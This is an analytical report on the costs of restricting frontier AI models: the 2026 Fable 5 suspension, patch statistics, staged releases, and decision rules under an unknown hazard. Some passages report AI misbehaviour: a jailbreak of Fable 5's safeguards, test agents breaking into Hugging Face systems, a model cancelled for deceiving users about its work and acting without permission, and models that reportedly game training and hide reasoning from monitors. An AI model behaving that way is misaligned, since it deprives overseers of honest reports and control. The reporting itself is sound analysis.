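Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Fixes for these projects came much more slowly. On May 22, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a copy on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The share of flaws with a known patch had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

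These figures may miss some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. The figures include flaws that other Claude models found. A patch also protects only the people who install it.

The shortage was mostly of people to check and fix the flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Business customers used Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That is more than three times the open-source total for the whole period. A security team that already knew of more flaws than it could fix may therefore have lost fairly little by not having access to Mythos Preview.

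Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's numbers for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, and found problems. The dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that high. Anthropic first reports the flaws that look worst, so some of Claude's ratings were bound to be too high. Still, the maintainers know their software best, so a count of "serious" flaws based on Claude's ratings is probably much too large.

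Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The Firefox figures are some evidence against this, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The blog's complaint that Anthropic withholds the details is harder to answer. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but nobody else can check most of the 10,000 as a result.

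To know what the restriction prevented, researchers would also need to know which of these flaws attackers would have found. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, more defenders would have had it too. The benefit of the restriction is the number of attacks that would have followed an open release minus the number that happened anyway, and nobody has estimated either.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

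On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for trusted partners. Three days later, the company received the government order that barred foreign nationals from both. It couldn't reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

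The government's letter did not describe the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to come from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

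Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two competitors' models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but an outside expert, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and similarly found no risk that other public models did not also pose.

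A government that has just learned of one way around a model's safeguards can reasonably worry that there are others. That worry could justify a few days' pause while experts test the model. It is a weaker reason to keep the model offline for 19 days when the method already found gave attackers nothing new.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on June 26. There were over 100 of them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, did not return until July 1. This order makes sense if the danger lies mainly in who can use a model.

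Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic has not said how many more. Suppose, hypothetically, that one programming request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99 percent of malicious requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. It would block about 200 harmless requests for every malicious one. Those users would lose only part of the benefit, because Anthropic sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

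### What the suspension cost

Some users turned to other companies' models. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, became the third most popular model among users who reached Kilo's programming tool through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Kilo benefits when people try alternatives, and its ranking does not show how many people switched or whether they had used Fable 5 before.

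Users may not have lost much if the substitutes were good enough. On a test of 100 research tasks, OpenRouter combined the answers of three cheaper models and came within one percentage point of Fable 5's score of 65.3 percent, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. But the test covered only research, and someone who needed Fable 5 for difficult programming could have lost much more.

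There is also little evidence on revenue. A press article reproduced in Link mailing list's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) says that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", mostly because of the government's decision, and later recovered, but it gives no amount. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* notes that the public revenue figures are two and a half months apart, too far to isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

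Uncertainty about access to Fable 5 may have driven away more customers than the suspension itself. On July 12, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was gaining users simply because people did not know how long they would have Fable 5. That was one developer's impression, and by then Anthropic's own limits on subscribers' use of the model had added to the uncertainty.

Restrictions could also burden companies that build AI models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such a company might have to make sure no foreign employee or contractor could reach the model, even indirectly through an automated system. For an international business, that could be harder than doing without the model.

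Commentators also predicted harms that are difficult to confirm. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. The forecaster FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before May 21, 2027, from 88 to 78 percent. Anthropic had already gone public by late November.

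Open-source patching rates give a rough upper limit on how much the order delayed defenders. From late May to early November, open-source projects patched about three of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard each day. If all that work had stopped during the two weeks when nobody had Mythos 5, about 45 patches would have come two weeks late. The real delay was probably much smaller, because maintainers already had a long list of flaws to fix and the order did not affect Mythos Preview. This estimate excludes the partners' private software, which has no daily figures.

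### Government review before release

GPT-5.6 went through a different process. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order calls the review voluntary. Officials were still designing it when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 later that month, according to O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

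At the government's request, OpenAI initially gave about 20 customers access to its new model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said that Sol, the most capable version, did not cross the company's risk threshold, but it could not rule out unforeseen dangers, especially if someone combined the model with other tools.

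OpenAI objected to making this kind of approval permanent, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems. The company did not estimate how much they lost. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who could use the model with "No law. No process. No oversight."

The limit ended within weeks, and subscribers were using Sol by July 12. But if every new model waited 30 days, the public would always be 30 days behind. Government experts could use that time to find some weaknesses before criminals did. They would learn little about misuse that appears only when millions of people have the model.

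The limit also did not restrict OpenAI's own use of Sol. Sol and an unreleased model were both involved when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer. Restrictions on customers could not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the most sensitive abilities, and to those models' safeguards. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The proposed score depends on how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would have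 scored very low on the first factor.

Such a score could have shortened the June suspension by giving both sides something specific to discuss. But it would not show how likely an attack is, or how much harm to users is acceptable to prevent one.

### Models that companies held back

In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5. This may not have been a safety decision, since the company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it never intends to release. It used Model 2 heavily for programming and producing data, so withholding it from the public did not remove the risks of using it internally.

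When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it restricted what the model could do rather than who could use it. The public could use the model for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. This approach should take very little away from ordinary users, since few of them need to write exploits.

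The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* puts the overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20 percent of computing power. This is one of the few safeguard costs with a published figure, and it falls mainly on the company and its customers.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. It had planned to launch the model in October, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions. It did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

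OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, the model it would have replaced. GPT-6.1 was better at writing and at finishing long tasks alone, but worse on both of these safety measures. Users still had Astra, so cancelling GPT-6.1 deprived them only of the improvement and prevented only the added risk. That makes the decision easier than one about a model with no predecessor. OpenAI did not publish how often either model deceived users, so outsiders cannot check whether the improvement was worth giving up.

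Two days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but at first gave it only to a small group of testers, with a focus on cyber defence. Google would widen access once it considered the model robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). On October 13, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

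Restricting a model for 13 days does the public little harm, but we may not learn much from it either. Professional defenders are among the people least likely to misuse a model, so even a month without an incident among them would be weak evidence of what criminals would do. Such a test is better for discovering weaknesses that skilled people can find by looking for them.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

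In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

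Anonymous staff at AI companies worried that training teaches models to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false version of it to the people monitoring them. If so, a model could do well on a company's tests because it cheated or hid its reasoning. The report is useful evidence of disagreement inside the companies, but we can't tell from anonymous accounts what share of the staff holds these views or how often the models behave this way.

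OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The public can benefit from a model it cannot use. For example, a company could use an unreleased model to solve an open mathematical problem, then publish the proof for everyone to read. Publishing results like this would reduce what the public loses when companies keep their models private. But the companies would choose which problems to work on, and they might never choose those of a hospital or a small business.

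### What it would take to measure the cost

Surgeons count every death soon after an operation, whatever its cause, and the trials of early surgery compared it with surveillance. AI companies have no similar count or comparison group for their restrictions. They could publish the number of users who lost access, the share who moved to another model, and the number of security teams that asked for help and did not get it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposed collecting such evidence, but none of the companies seems to have published it for the 2026 cases.

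A lottery could supply the missing comparison group. When more qualified security teams apply for early access than a company can admit, the company could choose among them at random, then compare how many serious flaws the admitted teams and the others fix over the next three months. Nobody would have to wait longer than they do now. The results would show how much early access helps defenders, but not how many attacks the restriction prevented.

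Counting lost users would not be enough, because attackers can switch models too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 19-day suspension costs users $95 million and that the model might otherwise be used in an attack that does $10 billion of damage. If the suspension removes the whole risk, it breaks even when the chance of an attack in those 19 days is 0.95 percent, which is a hazard of about 18 percent a year.

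If users can get 80 percent of the benefit from other models, the suspension costs only $19 million, and the break-even hazard falls to about 3.7 percent a year. But if attackers can also get 80 percent of the help elsewhere, the suspension prevents a fifth of the expected damage, and the break-even hazard returns to 18 percent. Substitutes make a suspension easier to justify only if they replace more of the benefit to ordinary users than of the help to attackers. Anthropic's tests in June suggested the opposite, since every other model it tested could write the exploit code that had alarmed the government.

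Surgery does most of its harm in the first weeks, whereas a restriction does harm every day it is in place and little after the company lifts it. Short restrictions therefore do relatively little harm, and companies have a reason to review restrictions often.

### Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran only on computers that the company or its business partners controlled. This control also let the company add a new classifier and restore the model to everyone on July 1.

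A developer has no such control over published weights, because people run their copies on their own computers. The developer also cannot make them use a classifier, because that is a separate program they can leave out.

After a developer withdraws a hosted model, a criminal who used it to find a flaw still knows about the flaw. If someone steals the weights, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them, so a company that relies on being able to withdraw a model also needs good security.

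The June suspension made open weights more attractive to some businesses. MiniMax advertised the open weights of M3 soon after Fable 5 went offline, and Kilo recommended them to companies that need to keep their data on their own computers. At least three hosting companies already offered M3, so no single company could switch it off for everyone. A business that moved to its own copy of M3 in June could keep using it after Fable 5 returned, and a later order to restrict M3 would be much harder to enforce.

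## How does the comparison fail when the hazard is unknown?

Given a single probability of disaster, we can easily work out whether restricting an AI model does more good than harm. But nobody has measured that probability, so people must use a range of estimates. If the range is wide enough, restriction does much more good than harm at the highest estimate and more harm than good at the lowest.

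### An example with a thousandfold range

Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting a model costs its developer and users $50 million a month. The feared harm is a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, and restriction would halve its probability. If the probability without restriction is p a month, the expected harm that restriction avoids each month is

0.5 × p × $100 billion.

This equals $50 million when p is 0.1 percent a month, which is the break-even probability and corresponds to the surgeon's break-even hazard. Suppose credible estimates of p range from 0.001 to 1 percent.

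| Monthly probability of the attack | Expected harm avoided each month | Result of restricting, after the $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.5 million | Loss of $49.5 million |
| 0.01% | $5 million | Loss of $45 million |
| 0.1% | $50 million | Break-even |
| 1% | $500 million | Gain of $450 million |

A thousandfold range is plausible, since Anthropic's estimates for new biological weapons differed by a factor of 400. Averaging experts' estimates doesn't settle how large the hazard is either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they put the probability of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 21 percent if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 12 percent with practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe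 meant, for example, over $100 billion in losses or over a million deaths.

Spread evenly over five years, 21 percent is about 0.4 percent a month, four times the break-even probability in the example. But that figure covers every AI model in the world. The company should restrict its model if it accounts for a third of the danger, or about 0.13 percent a month, but not if it accounts for a tenth, or about 0.04 percent.

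Forecasters in tournaments have given much lower estimates, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, partly because they were asked about far larger disasters, such as one causing 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, but a tenfold difference is enough to reverse the decision in the example.

### The mean and the median disagree

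Someone with no idea where in the range the truth lies might spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale. They would then put a third of it between 0.001 and 0.01 percent, a third between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, and a third between 0.1 and 1 percent. The median, with half of the belief on each side, is about 0.03 percent. For a range from a to b, the mean is

(b − a) / ln(b/a),

which comes to about 0.145 percent.

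The break-even probability lies between the median and the mean, so restriction is worth its cost at the mean but not at the median. It avoids about $72 million of expected harm a month at the mean and about $16 million at the median.

The company should use the mean to compare expected harms. Restriction has a two-thirds chance of costing more than it is worth, but the company would lose at most $50 million a month and could gain up to $450 million. People insure their houses for a similar reason, though most houses never burn down. About 90 percent of the expected harm comes from the third of the company's belief that puts the hazard above 0.1 percent.

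A board could easily miss that restricting the model has the lower expected harm. If its members ask only whether the risk is probably above the break-even level, they will answer no and leave the model in use.

### A bound that nobody can measure

The mean also depends on where the range ends. A reviewer might argue that the true probability could be as low as 0.00001 percent a month, or one in 10 million, and the company could not prove the reviewer wrong.

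If the company extends the range down to the reviewer's figure and keeps the even spread, the mean falls to about 0.087 percent. At that mean, restricting the model avoids about $43 million a month, so the company should leave it in use. The decision changes from restricting the model to leaving it in use when the bottom of the range falls below about one in 2.2 million.

The very low probabilities matter only because they reduce the weight on the high ones. The share above 0.1 percent falls from a third to a fifth, even though nobody has learned anything new about the dangerous end of the range. The top of the range matters even more. If the bottom stayed at its original value, lowering the top from 1 to 0.5 percent would also reverse the decision.

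An even spread on a logarithmic scale is also only one way to be neutral. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, used one observation, that life on Earth began early, to estimate how often life arises on young planets like ours. They concluded that life probably arises easily when they spread their prior belief evenly over the rate, but that it is probably rare when they spread it evenly over the inverse of the rate, which is the average wait for life to appear. In both cases, the prior almost entirely determined the conclusion.

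The same choices give very different answers for the AI model, even with the range fixed at 0.001 to 1 percent.

| What the belief is spread evenly over | Mean monthly probability | Expected harm avoided each month | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability | 0.50% | $250 million | Yes |
| The logarithm of the probability | 0.145% | $72 million | Yes |
| The average wait for an attack | 0.007% | $3.5 million | No |

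Experience would correct a bad choice very slowly. With the logarithmic spread, two years without an attack would lower the mean only from 0.145 to 0.133 percent. The mean would fall below the break-even level after about nine such years, and by then hardly anyone would still be using the model.

### Rare disasters that dominate the average

So far, we have assumed a fixed $100 billion in damage. A real disaster could do much more, and the largest disasters can account for most of the average damage even if they are extremely unlikely.

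Suppose a $100 billion attack has a monthly probability of 0.01 percent, and restriction would halve it. Restriction then avoids an expected $5 million of damage a month, which is less than it costs. Now suppose restriction would also halve the probabilities of disasters that cost $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion. If disasters become ten times rarer at each step, each size adds another $5 million, and the total of $20 million is still less than the cost of restriction. If they become only five times rarer, the larger disasters add $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, and the total of $75 million exceeds the cost. More than half of that total comes from the $100 trillion disaster, which has a probability below one in a million a month.

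As with estimates based on smaller incidents, a few years of records could fit either pattern. For many other kinds of disaster, researchers can also use physical or biological models, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that for AI it is hard even to say what the disaster would look like, for example what kind of biological weapon someone might design with an AI model's help.

A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about a distribution's parameters tends to fatten its tail, because we can learn a lot from data about ordinary outcomes but very little about extreme ones. If losses also grow without limit as people approach having nothing left to live on, the expected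 loss can be infinite, however many observations researchers collect.

An economist can avoid the infinity by setting a maximum loss, but the answer then depends on that maximum. In the example where disasters become five times rarer at each step, a maximum of $10 trillion gives a total of $35 million, so the company leaves the model in use, while a maximum of $100 trillion gives $75 million, so the company restricts it. For climate change, Weitzman thought the maximum should reflect something like the price of saving civilisation or the natural world, but nobody knows how to set that price.

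Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that an infinite expected loss requires special assumptions. In a simplified version of Weitzman's argument, a number α describes how strongly people want to avoid having very little to consume. A second number, k, describes how quickly the probability falls as consumption approaches zero, and a lower k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if

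k + 2 − α > 0.

It is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5 but infinite with α = 3.5 and k = 1, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. Nordhaus also pointed out that under Weitzman's assumptions, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of an impact with the Earth.

Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone can demand almost anything by describing a big enough disaster, if tiny probabilities count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people worry about are far from tiny. That is a fair reply for a risk of 0.4 percent a month, but not for the $100 trillion disaster in the example, which accounted for most of the expected harm with a probability below one in a million.

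Nordhaus's most useful point for AI is that an extreme disaster should affect a decision only if the decision can change how likely the disaster is. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they would be no reason to prefer one policy to another. Likewise, if the $100 trillion disaster would come from another company's model, restricting this one would avoid none of that $40 million. The total would fall back to $35 million, and the model should stay in use. Restriction could also have a fat tail, if it kept the model from people who would have used it to prevent a very large attack.

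### When the analysis itself is wrong

A risk estimate also assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

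Physicists calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine in the United States that smashes atomic nuclei together, had a chance below two in a billion per year of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk they calculated.

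The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in its safety case. The physicists had relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone considering the evidence would live on one that survived. A corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

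A lower estimate doesn't solve the problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that this estimate is wrong is much greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

In the AI example, suppose the company's analysis puts the monthly probability of the attack at 0.001 percent. A reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and that the true probability is 1 percent if it is. The overall probability is

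0.9 × 0.001% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.101%,

which is just above the break-even level. If the chance of a flaw is 5 percent, the result is about 0.051 percent and the company should leave the model in use. The company's own estimate hardly matters. Even if it were ten times lower, the reviewer's overall figure would still be just above 0.1 percent.

A 10 percent chance of a serious flaw seems plausible for an AI risk report. When Anthropic wrote its February report, it did not know that its biological filters had been off on its contractors' platforms for months. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have a related problem. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), they cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, so they may create a false sense of safety.

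The possibility of a flaw raises the risk figure in this example because the company's estimate is very low. If the company had put the probability at 1 percent, a flaw would more likely mean that it had exaggerated the danger.

A second, independent argument also helps. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the later collider would evaporate. They also argued that stable ones would be harmless if they kept their electric charge, and that if they lost it, similar black holes from space would already have destroyed certain stars. All three arguments would have to fail before the danger became plausible. Anthropic's arguments about misalignment give less of this protection because they are not independent.

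### A hazard that keeps changing

Even a good estimate may soon be out of date. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compare two cases from 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. By November, Anthropic had reported on a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of its tactical operations by itself. An estimate from early 2025 that assumed a person would direct each attack would no longer have been accurate by the end of the year.

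If the monthly probability in the example starts at 0.03 percent and doubles every four months, it passes the break-even level after about seven months. A company that reviewed its estimate once a year would leave the model unrestricted for about five months too long.

The decision itself can also change the hazard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the risks from AI as partly adversarial, a problem most engineers do not face. If a company announces that it will lift a restriction after three months without an attack, an attacker can wait three months, so the quiet period would be very weak evidence of safety.

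### Estimates from people with something to lose

The company that estimates the risk often loses money if the estimate is high. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Estimating risk is so uncertain and subjective that a company can get the result it wants and still make it look plausible.

In the example, the company could, without lying, extend the bottom of the range from 0.001 to 0.00001 percent, explain that it wanted to reflect the full uncertainty, and avoid a restriction that costs $50 million a month. Or it could exaggerate the cost. At $80 million a month, the break-even probability would be 0.16 percent, and the original mean of 0.145 percent would no longer justify restriction.

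People who want the model restricted can do the same in the other direction. If they raise the top of the range to 3 percent, the mean is about 0.24 percent, even with the bottom at its lowest value.

Bias can also be unconscious. Ord and colleagues note that scientists tend to find the results they expect, and that this bias may affect the risk models of both advocates and opponents of a technology.

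A neutral estimator would not be enough, because no single organisation has all the information. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious groups and society's weak points.

### What better data would not fix

If researchers solved all these problems and everyone agreed that the probability was 0.05 percent a month, restriction would avoid $25 million of expected harm a month and cost $50 million. Leaving the model in use would therefore produce a net gain of $25 million a month.

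But the company and its customers keep the benefits, worth $50 million, while other people bear much of the extra $25 million of expected harm. The possible victims of a cyberattack have not agreed to the risk, as a surgeon's patient has, and the company does not compensate them for it.

The experts in the Delphi study also judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation and nuclear power, where passengers and neighbours also depend on other people's precautions. Those industries have binding safety standards and liability rules, but comparable rules for AI are new or do not exist.

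Koessler and colleagues list consent as one of the conditions for accepting a risk, but a company cannot get consent from everyone its model might harm. An elected government can decide on the public's behalf, although some of the victims may live in other countries. Some safety rules give extra protection to people who cannot easily protect themselves. In the United States, for example, oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. A comparison of total costs and benefits does not give these people extra protection unless someone decides that harm to them should count for more.

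A single AI disaster can also harm many people at once, whereas one patient's aneurysm rupture doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose a million people each have a one in 10,000 chance of dying within a year. If the deaths are independent, between about 80 and 120 people will die in most years. If everyone depends on the same system, there might instead be a one in 10,000 chance that all million die and otherwise no deaths. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases. *R-BED* (2026) explains that expected losses add up the same way whether or not the losses are linked, but that the links matter for everything beyond the average.

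Most people would probably consider the second danger worse. Hospitals can treat a steady number of victims, but a country might never recover from losing a million people in a day. We could allow for this by counting a million deaths at once as worse than a million separate ones. Deciding how much worse requires a moral judgment that can't be derived from incident data.

Linked losses also make it harder to compensate victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that an insurer needs much more capital when losses vary widely, even if the average loss is the same. Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling many policies, but if one event can cost more than all the others combined, each new policy may add more catastrophic risk than its premium covers.

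Better data also would not show how to add up different kinds of harm. The example avoids this problem by measuring everything in dollars. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make a whole model unacceptable.

### Is a rough number better than none?

A company may still need to calculate despite these problems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when a choice is unavoidable, we have to use rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned about the danger also had no large statistical trials to support them.

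In the example, a company that compares expected harms and leaves the model in use is acting as if the probability of an attack is below 0.1 percent a month, or about 1.2 percent a year. If it publishes that figure, other people can say whether they believe it. That is harder when the company uses undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which Jackson and colleagues criticise in AI companies' safety policies.

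A rough estimate can also be enough to decide the easier cases. Restriction would be worthwhile at a cost of $400,000 a month even on the lowest of the original estimates, and would not be worthwhile at $600 million a month even on the highest. At $20 million a month, using the mean on the logarithmic scale would favour restriction whichever lower bound is used for the range, but spreading belief over the average wait would still favour leaving the model in use.

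At $50 million, the calculation shows the value of better information, though it does not settle whether to restrict the model. With the original range and the logarithmic spread, restricting the model produces an average net gain of about $22 million a month. If the company knew the true probability and restricted the model only when that was worthwhile, the average gain would be about $48 million. Knowing the true probability would therefore be worth about $26 million a month.

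People may treat a rough number as a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are. If a board sees only "0.145 percent" next to a break-even level of 0.1 percent, restriction looks like a fairly safe choice. If the board also sees the range of estimates and how the company distributed probability across it, a member can ask why the range stops at one in 100,000 and what would change if it extended down to one in 10 million.

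## Which decision rules work without a known hazard rate?

A company can often make a defensible decision without knowing the hazard rate. But every rule for doing so requires another judgment instead, usually about the highest hazard rate the company should take seriously.

The example from the last section shows what each rule needs. In that example, restricting a model costs $50 million a month and halves the chance of a $100 billion attack. The monthly probability of the attack could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 percent.

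### Above or below the line

Break-even analysis needs the least information, because the company only has to know whether the hazard is above or below one number. Doctors have used the same idea since the 1970s. Pauker and Kassirer, two American doctors, showed how to calculate a therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient despite being unsure of the diagnosis. If B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, the threshold is

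H / (B + H).

For the AI model, the "disease" is an attack that would happen this month without a restriction. If an attack is coming, the restriction prevents an average of $50 billion in damage and costs $50 million, so B is $49,950 million. If none is coming, the company wastes $50 million, so H is $50 million. The threshold is 50/50,000, or 0.1 percent, the same as the break-even probability.

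A threshold settles the decision when the whole range of estimates lies on one side of it. For aneurysms just below 5.5 cm, the upper confidence limit of the English rupture rate is 0.73 percent a year, far below the 2.2 percent at which Stone and colleagues found EVAR to be worth its cost by the American standard. A surgeon who accepts that standard can advise waiting without knowing whether the true rate is 0.3 or 0.7 percent.

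In the AI example, some estimates fall above the break-even threshold and others below it, so break-even analysis can't settle the decision. The company also has to know how much of the danger the restriction would remove. If it removed only a tenth because attackers could easily switch to other models, the threshold would rise to 0.5 percent.

### Planning for the worst case

In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a rule for people who cannot settle on one probability. For each option, the person finds the worst expected result under any probability they can't rule out. They then choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad.

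The table shows each option's expected monthly loss and its regret, which is how much worse the option is than the best choice at that hazard rate.

| Monthly hazard | Loss if the model stays in use | Loss if the company restricts it | Regret of leaving it in use | Regret of restricting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $1 million | $50.5 million | 0 | $49.5 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $100 million | 0 | 0 |
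| 1% | $1,000 million | $550 million | $450 million | 0 |

A hazard of 1 percent is the worst case for both options. The company would expect to lose $550 million with the restriction and $1,000 million without it, so it should restrict the model.

Lowering the bottom of the range does not affect this result, although it reversed the decision when the company averaged over the whole range. The decision now depends only on the top of the range. The company restricts the model if the top is above 0.1 percent and leaves it in use if the top is below that. A company that was almost sure the hazard was 0.001 percent would still have to restrict the model if it couldn't rule out 0.11 percent. Manski (2018) notes in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty* that the statistician Savage called planning for the worst outcome "ultrapessimistic".

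### Minimising regret

Savage preferred the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The economist Manski has applied this rule to medicine, and discusses the general problem of choosing treatments without known probabilities in *Treatment under Ambiguity*. In the AI example, the largest regret is $450 million for leaving the model in use and $49.5 million for restricting it, so this rule also favours restriction.

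Manski shows that a doctor who uses the regret rule to choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment acts as if the probability of disease were at the midpoint of its range. A doctor who uses the worst-case rule acts as if it were at the top. In the AI example, the midpoint is about 0.5 percent, five times the break-even level.

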